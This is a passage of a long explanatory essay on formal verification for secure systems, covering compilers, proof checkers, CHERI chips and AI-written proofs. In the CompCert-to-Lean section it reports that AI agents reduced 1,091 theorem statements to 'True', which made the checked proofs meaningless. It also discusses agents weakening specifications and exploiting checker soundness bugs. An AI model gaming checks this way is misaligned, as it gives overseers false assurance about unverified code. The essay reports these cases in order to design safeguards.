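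Much of the helicopter's software had no proof. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, and the engineers relied on the mission computer to shield it from the outside world. The networking code was ordinary C. The rewritten communication programs used Ivory, a language that guarantees memory safety but not that a program does the right thing. Nobody proved a theorem about the security of the whole aircraft, and the team's work didn't cover radio jamming or attackers who steal an authorised user's identity.

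The test was demanding because the attackers began inside the system, but the helicopter was also well suited to compartments because it can fly safely even if its camera is compromised. A hospital's records system is different because the software most likely to have bugs also needs access to every patient's file. Putting that software in a compartment would stop an attacker from moving on to the ventilators, but the attacker could still steal the records.

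Compartments would not satisfy a universal mandate, since the software inside them has no proof. They might satisfy a critical-infrastructure mandate that required only a proof that a break-in can't spread. They also cost much less than a full replacement. The project that rebuilt the software of the helicopter and a small drone had a budget of US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. A successor project has since run unmodified mission software for a group of drones in a virtual machine on seL4, though only in simulation (Collins Aerospace, 2025).

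### What an AI data centre would still lack

The company Neutrality is building a cloud-hosting platform, Atoll, on seL4, and promises a mathematical proof that customers' workloads are isolated from one another. An AI data centre would need more, because its servers have many cores and the current seL4 proofs cover only one. Many of these servers also use x86-64 processors, for which seL4 has no security proofs and no verified version that hosts virtual machines. A flaw in the unverified version, fixed in the July 2026 release, let a hostile virtual machine, together with the program managing it, run its own code inside the kernel.

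GPUs are a bigger problem. A GPU can read and write the computer's main memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or hostile driver could use it to overwrite the kernel. The seL4 proofs assume that no device does this. Servers have a component called an IOMMU that can restrict which memory a device may reach, but none of the seL4 proofs cover it.

AMD's GPU driver for graphics and computing is the largest driver in Linux, with 5.2 million lines of code excluding comments and blank lines, according to *Modern AMD graphics driver surpasses six million lines of code*. That is about 600 times as much code as seL4, although much of it is automatically generated lists of hardware registers.

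Engineers could put the driver in a compartment, as Boeing did with the camera software, and a correctly configured IOMMU would then prevent it from accessing the kernel. But the driver loads the programs that the GPU runs and manages the memory that holds the AI model. An attacker who controlled the driver might be able to copy the model or start an unapproved program without leaving the compartment.

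A small, proved program between the driver and the GPU might solve part of this. It would check each program before the GPU could load it, much as the helicopter's encryption program checked commands before they reached the flight computer. To write the checker's specification, engineers would need the manufacturer to supply an exact description of every command the GPU accepts.

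## What would have to change in languages, compilers and proof tools?

Most proofs, including the main one for seL4, are about source code, which a compiler translates into the machine code that a processor runs. If the compiler has a bug, the machine code can violate a rule that the source code has been proved to follow.

Suppose a program should keep a pump running unless two sensors both report a leak, so its source code has to compute "not both". *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes a bug in one experimental compiler, which printed the wrong name for a rarely used instruction and so turned "not both" into "both". The compiled program would run the pump only when both sensors reported a leak, even though a proof about the source code would still be valid.

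Mainstream compilers have many such bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues present Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to find compilers that translate them wrongly. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. Su, Afshari and colleagues recall in *EMI Testing* that GCC, the compiler most Linux developers use, miscompiled the Linux kernel in 2014.

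### Carrying a proof down to the machine code

One remedy is a verified compiler. Its developers prove once that it always preserves the meaning of a program, and everyone who uses it benefits. However, the developers need a new proof for every optimisation they add.

Translation validation checks the compiler's output for each program instead of proving the compiler correct. The seL4 team does this with GCC. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, Gernot Heiser, who leads the seL4 work, argues that this is safer for seL4 than using a verified compiler. The seL4 proofs are in Isabelle and the best-known verified compiler is in Rocq, so nobody can be certain that the two projects interpret C the same way.

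One can also ignore the compiler and prove the finished machine code safe, as Necula and Lee did. This leaves the smallest trusted base, but machine code lacks the variable names and structure that make source code easier to reason about, and each type of processor needs its own proof. AI systems have begun to write such proofs (see the section on costs).

### What CompCert guarantees

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote for the C language. Its theorem applies if CompCert finishes compiling the program and the program never does anything that the C standard leaves undefined. The compiled program's observable behaviour is then one that the source program allows. Observable behaviour includes whether the program stops and which inputs and outputs it performs, in order.

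The second condition is important for safety because C doesn't define what happens when a program reads a fourth item from a three-item array. CompCert guarantees nothing about a program that does this. Somebody must first show that the program is memory-safe, and CompCert then preserves that property in the compiled code.

CompCert translates a program in a series of small steps, each with a proof that the program's behaviour stays within what the previous version allowed. Together, these proofs establish the theorem for the whole chain. Some steps use translation validation. For example, the code that selects which values to keep in the processor's registers has no proof, but a verified checker examines its output each time.

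The theorem covers only what CompCert does after it has read and interpreted the program's text and before it prints the result as assembly code, the readable form of machine code. Other tools then assemble that code and link it with libraries. Monniaux and Boulmé looked for bugs across the whole system and found none in the verified parts. Most of the bugs they found were in the final stage, where unproved code expands and prints instructions. One of these, a mistaken test in the code for copying blocks of memory, made CompCert silently produce wrong programs for four families of processor.

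They also found errors in CompCert's model of the processor, which omitted some registers that certain operations overwrite. These errors seem to have done no harm, because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation, proved it correct against the faulty model, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

Random testing with Csmith found bugs in the unproved parts of early versions of CompCert. Yang and colleagues then tested a 2011 version for about six years of processor time without finding a case where it generated wrong code, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). CompCert had none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. This comparison is some of the best evidence that a proof prevents bugs in practice.

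### Airbus and the 12% gain

Bernardi and colleagues list CompCert among the industrial successes of formal methods because it improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%. Worst-case time matters most in flight control because every calculation has to finish before its deadline.

The figure comes from an experiment reported in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, by Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues. Airbus could not inspect its usual compiler, which it bought from another company. To satisfy the aviation rules, its engineers turned off the compiler's optimisations, so that each standard building block of the software always became one of a few known patterns of machine code, which they could test. This made the code slow. A block that added two numbers fetched both from memory, added them and stored the result, even if the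 next block needed that result immediately. CompCert could keep the numbers in registers, which often left only the addition.

The 12% is therefore a gain over a compiler with its optimisations switched off. With them fully on, the ordinary compiler gained 18.4%, so CompCert recovered about two-thirds of the speed-up Airbus had been giving up for safety. A second study, *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, used about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight control program, and found an average gain of 10.6% per task. Airbus was then still working out how to use CompCert's proof to meet the aviation rules.

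CompCert suits this sort of software well. A control platform for nuclear plants also uses it and avoids all of its unproved extensions, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). CompCert would be much harder to use for a whole Linux system, because much Linux software depends on GCC's own additions to C and CompCert does not model several threads running at once.

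### Moving CompCert to Lean in six weeks

Proofs written for one proof assistant generally don't work in another. CompCert's proofs are in Rocq, while much of the recent AI work on proofs uses Lean, so a project in Lean could not build on them. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports that one expert directing a team of AI coding agents moved CompCert's verified core to Lean in about six weeks. The corresponding Rocq code has 149,038 lines. CompCert's first version had 42,000 lines and took about three person-years.

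The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, then proved 4,908 outstanding claims. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to them gave technical direction. But the agents had the original proofs to work from, so this was easier than verifying a new compiler.

The most worrying finding, from a review before the main proving began, was that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to the single word "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True" immediately, because there is nothing to prove. Without the review, the project could have ended with a complete set of checked proofs, many of which established nothing. Wang and colleagues completed eleven broad rounds of review before letting the agents produce proofs on a large scale, for statements the agents were not supposed to change.

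The Lean port covers only one family of processors and still leaves the stages at either end of CompCert unproved, but it may be easier to improve than the Rocq version. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent 24 hours to make each version produce faster programs while keeping the theorem intact. On a set of small tests, programs from the resulting Lean version ran 11.7% faster than those from the original CompCert, and programs from the resulting Rocq version ran 2.3% faster. The researchers ran the experiment only once for each version, and some of the difference existed before the agent started.

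### What a language can rule out

A programming language can prevent some flaws without requiring the programmer to write a proof. Rust allows a piece of data to have many readers or one writer at any moment, but not both. Suppose one part of a program is going through a list while another part adds to it. The list may outgrow its space and move, leaving the first part reading memory that now holds something else. C allows this, but Rust's compiler rejects the program. When a program looks up a list item by its position, Rust usually checks the position as the program runs, and stops the program if the position is past the end of the list.

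The most useful figures on how much this helps come from Google, which reported in November 2025 that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, from 76% in 2019. It had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of its C and C++. Attackers and researchers have had longer to study the older code, which may explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of several thousand. Google achieved the decline mainly by writing new code in safer languages, and left most of the old code in place.

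The one flaw was in a section marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that Rust's compiler can't check. Rust also doesn't ensure that a program does what it should. For example, a memory-safe hospital program can still display the wrong patient's record.

SPARK, Dafny and Verus let programmers state what the code should do. SPARK is based on Ada, a language that the US military once required, and Verus works with Rust. For a function that withdraws money from an account, a programmer might write:

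    requires: amount ≤ balance
    ensures:  new balance = old balance − amount

An automatic prover then tries to show that whenever the first line is true, the code meets the second. If the programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, the prover will not accept the function. For harder code, the programmer often has to add intermediate facts for the prover to establish.

### From a public standard to Windows

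Microsoft's work on SymCrypt shows how these pieces fit together in a product. One of the algorithms, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key in a way that should resist quantum computers. It works with remainders after division by 3,329, and it needs them constantly. Division is slow, so the code multiplies instead. Ho and colleagues give a simplified version:

    quotient = (x × 1,290,168) ÷ 2³², rounded down
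    result   = x − quotient × 3,329

If x is 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671, which is correct. The specification is that for every x below 6,658, the function finishes without an error and returns the remainder of x divided by 3,329.

The constant 1,290,168 is 2³² ÷ 3,329, rounded up. If a programmer rounded it down instead, the function would fail for exactly one of the 6,658 permitted inputs, x = 3,329, where it would return 3,329 instead of 0. A test of 100 random inputs would miss this more than 98% of the time. Testing every input is feasible for a function this small, but not for the whole algorithm.

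A tool called Charon takes the program from the Rust compiler after the early stages of compilation, and another called Aeneas translates it into Lean. The Rust function changes x in memory, while the Lean version takes the old value and returns a new one, as a mathematical function would. This translation is valid because Rust guarantees that nothing else can read or change x in the meantime. In C, somebody would have to prove that first. The proof in Lean must then show that the arithmetic never overflows or goes below zero, and that the result is the right remainder. For this function, Lean's automatic tools find nearly all of the proof, and a person writes only two lines.

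The engineers copy the specification from the published standard into Lean, as nearly line by line as they can, so that a reviewer can read the two side by side. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, they can also run the Lean version on the standard's official test cases to catch copying errors. When they started, Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. An AI agent now takes about a week to formalise, write and verify a whole new algorithm, followed by a few days of human review.

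The first release covers ML-KEM and another standard algorithm, SHA-3, in the code that Microsoft ships in preview versions of Windows. Ho and colleagues found minor flaws in the deployed code. The Rust code is generally faster than the C code it replaces. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used similar tools on cryptographic code for the Ethereum network in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*.

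Cryptography is a favourable case for proof because it has precise public standards and its code mostly does arithmetic. Aeneas doesn't support concurrency or raw pointers (bare memory addresses), and its support for unsafe Rust is limited. Operating systems and drivers use all of these heavily. The proofs also depend on the Rust compiler being correct, and Microsoft has no equivalent of CompCert for Rust.

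### Bugs in the proof checkers

All this work relies on the proof checker, which can have bugs too. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a proof of something false. If the checker accepts a proof of one contradiction, that contradiction can be used to prove any statement. Under a universal mandate, an attacker who found such a bug could attach a "proof of safety" to any program.

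Lean's proof checker is called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in it within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes (2026) play down that bug's importance, because an attacker had to run a hostile program alongside the checker to exploit it, and such a program could already make Lean accept bad proofs in cruder ways.

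The second was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it because of a bug in how the kernel handled certain user-defined data types. The kernel built a simplified version of the type that left out any parameter the definition never used, so it never checked what the author had supplied for that parameter. Kumar's proof put a meaningless expression there and derived a contradiction from it. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a fix ready an hour after they received a report.

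Careful users of Lean also run a second checker. The main one, nanoda, is a separate program by a different author, and it did not have this bug. But a slightly outdated version of nanoda also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug that its author had fixed only a week before. The proof used an expression that the first checker never examined and that nanoda examined incorrectly. Lean (2026) now advises anyone who might receive a malicious proof to keep both checkers up to date.

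Later bugs included one outside the kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean appearing to accept a very short proof of the theorem because of a flaw in how Lean cuts up text. Other tools have similar problems. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that its author used an AI model to search five verification tools and found confirmed soundness bugs in four of them, including Rocq and Verus, but not in ACL2, an older system.

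Monniaux and Boulmé think bugs in Rocq matter very little for CompCert. Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, but an honest developer is very unlikely to hit one by accident and prove a false theorem without noticing. Under a mandate, we could no longer assume that developers are honest. The proofs would come from strangers and AI systems, some of which would have a strong reason to look for these bugs, and AI models are evidently good at finding them.

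The natural defence is to accept a proof only if several independent checkers agree. Lean (2026) runs a public "arena" in which anyone can enter a checker and compare it with the others. But one of these checkers, lean4lean, is not really independent, according to the arena's own description. Its author derived it from the official kernel, so it had the July bug too. Several truly separate checkers would make an attack much harder, since one false proof would have to pass all of them. They would also have to be easy to update, which is a problem for the proposal to put the checker in hardware, because any soundness bug in a checker built permanently into a chip would last as long as the chip.

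### When a proof stops working

A proof can also fail when nobody has changed the code. Ochem, the chief product officer of AdaCore, which makes SPARK tools, proved some code for copying memory safely. Seven years later the code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it (*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem, 2026). SPARK's prover searches for a proof each time it runs, and the new version searched differently. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and had put it off for years. In 2026 an AI agent did it in about an hour, with a few hints.

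Proof-carrying code avoids part of this problem, because a new version of the search tool can't break a proof the producer has already shipped. But each update to the program still needs a new proof, and by then the tools may have changed too. Ho and colleagues say that code changes and tool updates typically require many repairs.

For software that changes every week, proof repairs would have to be automatic. Microsoft already regenerates its Lean model and reruns the proofs when the Rust code changes. A failure means either that the proof needs updating or that the change has introduced a bug, and somebody has to find out which. If an agent can usually do this in an hour, weekly updates are practical. Occasionally, though, a change breaks proofs throughout the system, like the one to seL4 that took a person-year to repair. If such a change fixed a security hole, the company would have to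 either leave the hole open until the proofs were repaired or break the law by shipping the fix without them.

An agent that repairs proofs unsupervised could also make a failing proof pass by weakening the theorem, as happened by mistake with CompCert's 1,091 statements. A sensible rule would let agents rewrite proofs freely but require a person to approve any change to a specification. Most weekly updates would then need no human review of their proofs or specifications, but new features would, because they usually change what the program is supposed to do.

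## What would have to change in chips?

Proofs about software assume that the processor carries out each instruction as a mathematical model of the processor describes. If a real processor divides two numbers wrongly, or lets one program read another's memory, the proof is still valid but the computer may not be safe.

### Describing what a processor should do

Manufacturers have traditionally described their instruction sets in manuals, using a mixture of English and informal code that two engineers might read differently. Cambridge University researchers and their colleagues developed Sail, a language for defining instruction sets precisely instead. In Sail, each instruction is a function that takes the contents of the registers and memory and returns their new contents. Tools turn these definitions into a form that proof assistants can use and into an emulator that runs real programs.

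The body that governs RISC-V, an open instruction set, has adopted a Sail model as its formal reference. Arm keeps its own definition, which researchers translate into Sail automatically. The definition for Morello, an experimental Arm processor, is 62,000 lines long, or 210,000 once translated for Isabelle, according to the team's account on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog. A public model also saves software teams from copying instructions out of manuals by hand, which the SymCrypt team did.

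Models can be wrong too, so researchers run the emulator on the manufacturer's tests. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) presents another RISC-V model, with 131 machine-checked lemmas in Rocq, but running the official tests on it still exposed places where people had misread the manual.

### The Intel division bug

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. For example, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium returned 1.33374. The chip worked out each quotient digit by digit, using a built-in table to choose the digits, and five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Intel estimated that about one in 9 billion random divisions would go wrong. The company took a $475 million charge to replace the chips and write off its inventory.

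Nobody can test every division, because two 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible combinations. Intel therefore funded university research on formal verification and began to prove its arithmetic circuits correct. For the Core i7, released in 2008, its engineers used proofs instead of the usual testing to check the part of the processor that executes instructions. Such proofs often take little computing time. In 2023 engineers reported a proof for a 64-bit divider that took 7.5 hours to run, and a company has to run it only once for each version of a design.

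To check whole processors, companies still rely mainly on simulation. They run test programs on a simulated design and on a reference model, and look for differences. *LACE* (2026) reports that recent work on RISC-V mostly uses this method, and points out that the method assumes the reference model has no bugs. But *LACE* warns that formal verification may not scale to high-performance processors. Proof tools for circuits often have to account for every state the design could be in, and each extra bit of storage can double the number of states.

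### Proving a whole processor

Engineers write a chip design as code in a hardware language such as Verilog. The code determines what each storage element will hold after the next clock tick. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) proved that if such a design and its Sail model start in the same state, the two will read and write memory in the same way forever.

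This is hard because the model finishes one instruction before starting the next, while the processor works on several at once. Ploix and colleagues attached a copy of the model to the processor. As each instruction leaves the stage that executes it, the model calculates the correct result, which travels through the processor with the instruction. The proof shows that every change the instruction makes agrees with that result. Further proofs show that nothing else changes between instructions and that the processor never gets stuck. These proofs required many facts that stay true from one clock tick to the next, and the researchers found nearly all of them by hand.

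They found about 30 bugs, mostly in CHERI, a feature that limits which memory a program can reach. One bug was in the check that the last byte of each access was inside the permitted region. The processor subtracted the size of the access from the region's upper limit and compared the address with the result. If the limit was 0 and the program tried to access 4 bytes, the subtraction wrapped round to 4,294,967,292, and the program could reach memory outside its region.

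CHERIoT-Ibex is a very simple processor for small devices. It has no cache, virtual memory or branch prediction. Even so, the proof leaves out the circuits for multiplication and division, and assumes that memory always responds within 10 clock cycles. The researchers also had to modify the official Sail model. Arm has applied similar methods to much more complex processors, but those proofs covered only a limited number of steps and left out exceptions and memory management. The Morello team said that proving their own processor's circuits correct was beyond the state of the art.

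AI may change this. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing AI agents for five weeks to produce a verified compiler, an application and a small RISC-V processor, then submitting the processor for manufacture. The processor is only partly proved. In the first version submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs that Lean had checked, and the rest came from ordinary Verilog that AI agents wrote. I don't know of a published proof of a complete server processor.

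### How CHERI works

New chips could also make some software proofs unnecessary. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number that gives a memory address, and a buggy program can set it to any value. CHERI, a design from Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as "read" or "write".

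Suppose a list of three 8-byte items occupies addresses 1000 to 1023. The program receives a capability for exactly that region:

    address:     1000
    limits:      1000 up to, but not including, 1024
    permissions: read, write
    tag:         valid

To read item 2, the program moves the address forward to 1016. The processor checks that the tag is valid, that the capability permits reading, and that all 8 bytes are within the limits. All three checks pass, so the read goes ahead. Item 3 would start at 1024, which is outside the limits, so the processor stops the program before it reads any of item 3.

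The tag is a single bit that prevents forgery. Programs can't write to it directly, and the hardware clears it whenever a program overwrites any part of the capability with ordinary data. A program can make new capabilities only from ones it already has, and the new ones can't have wider limits or more permissions than the originals.

The Morello team proved in Isabelle that no sequence of instructions can break this last rule, except through a few defined routes for handing control to other software, such as the operating system. The main proof took two people about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. It revealed three errors in the design that would have broken the rule, and Arm fixed them before making the chip. The proof covers the instruction set but not the circuits.

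One proof about a CHERI chip provides much of memory safety for every program compiled for it, including old C code that nobody will ever verify. Grisenthwaite (2022), of Arm, quotes a Microsoft estimate that CHERI, together with other defences, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the security issues Microsoft studied. But CHERI stops a faulty program instead of correcting it, which could be dangerous in a ventilator. Programs that divide up a large block of memory themselves also need changes, because otherwise a pointer to one piece can be used to reach the whole block.

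### What CHERI costs

Most C and C++ code needs few changes to run on CHERI. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to move databases to it. The researchers added 140 lines to Redis, which has 281,000 (0.05%), and 35 lines to SQLite, which has 404,000 (0.009%). They couldn't move MySQL because it depends on the cryptographic library OpenSSL, and they found no suitable version.

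The effect on speed varies widely. *Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) tested 20 programs on Morello. The table combines some of its results with two from the database study.

| Program | Slowdown on Morello | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA.cpp, generating text with a language model | 1.3% | Sun and colleagues |
| Redis, a database held in memory | 5% | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
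| LevelDB, a storage library, with its data in memory | 53% | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
| SQLite, a small database | 61% | Sun and colleagues |
| QuickJS, which runs JavaScript | 166% | Sun and colleagues |

Capabilities are twice as long as ordinary 64-bit pointers, so programs that follow many pointers slow down the most. QuickJS also used 55% more memory. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves few pointers. One of the multiplication tests ran slightly faster with CHERI.

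Arm had only a year to adapt an existing processor, so Morello is probably slower than a commercial chip would be. *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports an average slowdown of 15% on a standard set of programs, using a mode that gives up some protection to avoid a weakness in the chip's design. Two design changes reduced the slowdown to 6%. The researchers, who include CHERI's developers, estimate 2 to 3% for a fully optimised processor, which nobody has yet built. CHERI added less than 6% to the area of the processor cores and their caches.

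Arm already sells a lower-overhead alternative, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), in commercial processors. It gives each block of memory and each pointer one of 16 labels, and stops the program if a pointer's label doesn't match the label of the memory it tries to access. It slowed the databases by about 10% or less. But a stray pointer will have the right label about one time in 15 by chance, so an attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed.

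In December 2026, people still can't buy an ordinary laptop or server with CHERI. Arm made only a limited run of Morello boards for testing (Microsoft, *An Armful of CHERIs*, 2022). The first commercial chips are for small devices. SCI Semiconductor planned to show its first ICENI microcontrollers in March 2026 (Embedded Computing Design, 2026), and it raised money in September to increase production (Today's Startup News, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M*, 2026). Codasip is concentrating on CHERI processor designs for other firms to license (Cox, *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*, 2026). In March its engineers were still measuring one of these designs on a reprogrammable test chip at 100 MHz (Shaw, *CHERI performance (continued...)*, 2026), while Morello runs at 2.5 GHz.

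### Timing leaks

Sail models define what an instruction does but not how long it takes. Attackers can use that timing to steal secrets, as in the Spectre attacks that researchers revealed in 2018.

A program might check that i is less than the length of a list before reading item i. Fast processors guess that i is in range before the comparison finishes, read the item, and undo the work if the guess was wrong. If i is too large, the processor may briefly read a secret stored after the list and use it to choose what to load next. It then discards the result, but what it loaded stays in the cache. An attacker can work out the secret by timing later reads. A proof that the program never reads past the end of the list would still be correct, because the proof's model of the processor leaves out both the guessing and the cache.

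Proofs can rule out some timing leaks if they model the circuits in detail. Researchers using a method called VeriCHERI found that even CHERIoT-Ibex, a simple processor, could reveal a little information about any word in memory through timing. Ploix and colleagues acknowledge that their own proof could not have detected this leak.

Preventing such leaks can make programs much slower. *BLACKOUT* (2025) extends CHERI so that programs can't let secret data affect their timing. On a set of small tests, the combined protection slowed programs by an average of 32% or 52%, depending on how the researchers built the programs. Designers of a fast server processor would probably have to rethink the guessing itself, which provides much of the processor's speed.

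### Memory errors, tampering and altered chips

In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. This breaks the assumption that memory keeps what a program stores in it. The problem has worsened as manufacturers have packed memory more densely. In 2014 researchers needed at least 139,000 accesses to flip a bit, but by 2020 fewer than 5,000 were enough on some chips.

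A memory chip could count the accesses to each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their data is corrupted. Engineers could prove that the counting works and that no row is accessed more than a set number of times before its neighbours are refreshed. That limit has to come from measurements, and it may be wrong for a new chip or a hotter room. Adding counters means changing the memory chips, and the extra refreshes take time and energy.

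Someone holding the device can also flip bits by disturbing its power supply or aiming a laser at it. If a chip stores "locked" as 00 and "unlocked" as 01, one flipped bit unlocks it. If it uses 000000 and 111111 and treats any other pattern as an attack, it can detect as many as five flipped bits. Engineers can prove this about the design, but they can't prove that an attacker won't flip all six. CHERI has a similar weakness, since one flipped tag could turn ordinary data into a valid capability. The usual defence is to duplicate circuits and compare their results, but duplicating a whole processor core roughly doubles the area.

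Finally, the factory may not build the chip as designed. Hickey used automated tools to check that the detailed circuit matched the Verilog, but left the physics of the chip outside the proof. Inspectors can look for added or altered circuits by taking chips apart and photographing them layer by layer, but this destroys the chips, and researchers have shown that some alterations are very hard to see. Cryptographic proofs of execution, such as those from FlashProve, would expose an altered chip that gave wrong answers, but not one that leaked secrets.

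### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Many of these defences are most practical in a root of trust, the small part of a computer that holds its basic keys and checks the first software to run. It does little work, so speed matters less than in the main processor.

OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, and its first chip is already in Chromebooks. OpenTitan (2026) plans to make CHERI optional in the next version, so that customers with certified software don't have to change it. Its processor is a version of Ibex, which Microsoft developed into CHERIoT-Ibex. Ploix and colleagues also verified standard Ibex, in a simpler configuration than OpenTitan's, and found a bug in its memory protection. After certain changes to the protection settings, the processor checked the next instruction against the old settings. They don't consider this a significant vulnerability, but extensive testing had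 missed it.

Caliptra is an open root of trust that manufacturers build into larger data-centre chips, including processors and GPUs. EE World Online's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* explains that Caliptra gives chips from different companies a common way to prove their identity and report what software they started. Caliptra is therefore a likely foundation for any AI chip that has to refuse unproved code. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells related technology, reports that the server-chip company ASPEED already uses Caliptra.

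According to Help Net Security, the Caliptra flaw from Anthropic's December 2026 study was in the process for updating firmware, the low-level software built into the chip. The flaw broke a short rule that the chip must never run firmware it has not verified. Trying to prove that rule for updates as well as normal start-up should have exposed the error.

Proving everything about Caliptra would be much harder. Caspia Technologies (2026) says it has more than 300,000 lines of hardware code, and reports finding 10 critical problems in its analysis. According to one group of findings, an attacker could change stored states by flipping only a few bits. Caspia sells the tool that produced these results, so they need independent confirmation.

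### Graphics processors and closed firmware

The public knows much less about how GPUs work. Nvidia publishes a manual for PTX, an intermediate language for GPU programs, and researchers have formally modelled parts of the language. An Nvidia program called ptxas translates PTX into the instructions the company's chips execute, but Nvidia doesn't publish a complete definition of those instructions.

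A proof about PTX code therefore depends on ptxas, which has many bugs. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes using AI to write a tool that generates random GPU programs, much as Csmith does for C. In about ten days, the tool found roughly 80 programs that ptxas translated wrongly, although some of the errors probably result from the same bug. Translation validation could solve this problem for individual programs, but it needs an exact definition of the instructions ptxas produces.

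Closed firmware poses a similar problem. A PC runs start-up code called UEFI firmware before it loads its operating system, and each manufacturer ships its own version. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at both companies independently found a critical flaw that lets attackers bypass secure boot, and that updates are still reaching users.

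Manufacturers could keep their circuits and firmware secret and still let an outside auditor check a proof that these match a published model of the chip. But they would have to publish the model, because GPU programmers need it to prove what their programs will do on the chip.

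## What does a proof cost, and how far has AI cut the price?

Until recently, nearly all of the cost of a proof was specialists' time. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of code required half a person-day and 23 lines of proof.

### The old price of proving Linux

Linux has about 43 million lines, so at the same rate a proof would take roughly 99,000 person-years. The LionsOS designers estimate that the seL4 proof cost $350 per line, or about $150,000 per person-year. At that price, a proof of Linux would cost about $15 billion.

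The shortage of people was a bigger obstacle than the money. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. Five hundred people would need almost 200 years to write them for Linux alone.

This estimate is too high in some respects. The line count includes comments and documentation, which need no proof. The seL4 team also expected a second kernel of the same size to take only 6 person-years. At that rate, Linux would take about 30,000 person-years.

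But the straight line probably understates the total effort, because effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Linux is about 4,900 times as long as seL4. If its specification were longer by the same factor, proving Linux correct in one piece would take about 490 million person-years. Effort would grow in a straight line if engineers could prove thousands of small parts separately, but Linux's shared memory prevents that.

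Few companies wanted proofs at these prices. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users rather than developers suffer from the bugs.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest test of whether AI changes this is a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

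The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests on open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the library, for instance to an image decoder. Claude turned the tests into theorems that say, roughly:

*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

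An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if something has gone wrong. A fuzzer might try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 for each entry point, nearly four times as many as the seL4 team wrote for a whole kernel. Machine code takes more lines to reason about than C does, and Claude had little reason to be brief, because nobody was going to read the proofs.

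The project also found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several. In one decompression program, a counter could drop below zero, which could make the program write outside its permitted memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers were unlikely to find it because they mostly try small inputs, which run faster. Another bug let a program bypass a restriction on loading files.

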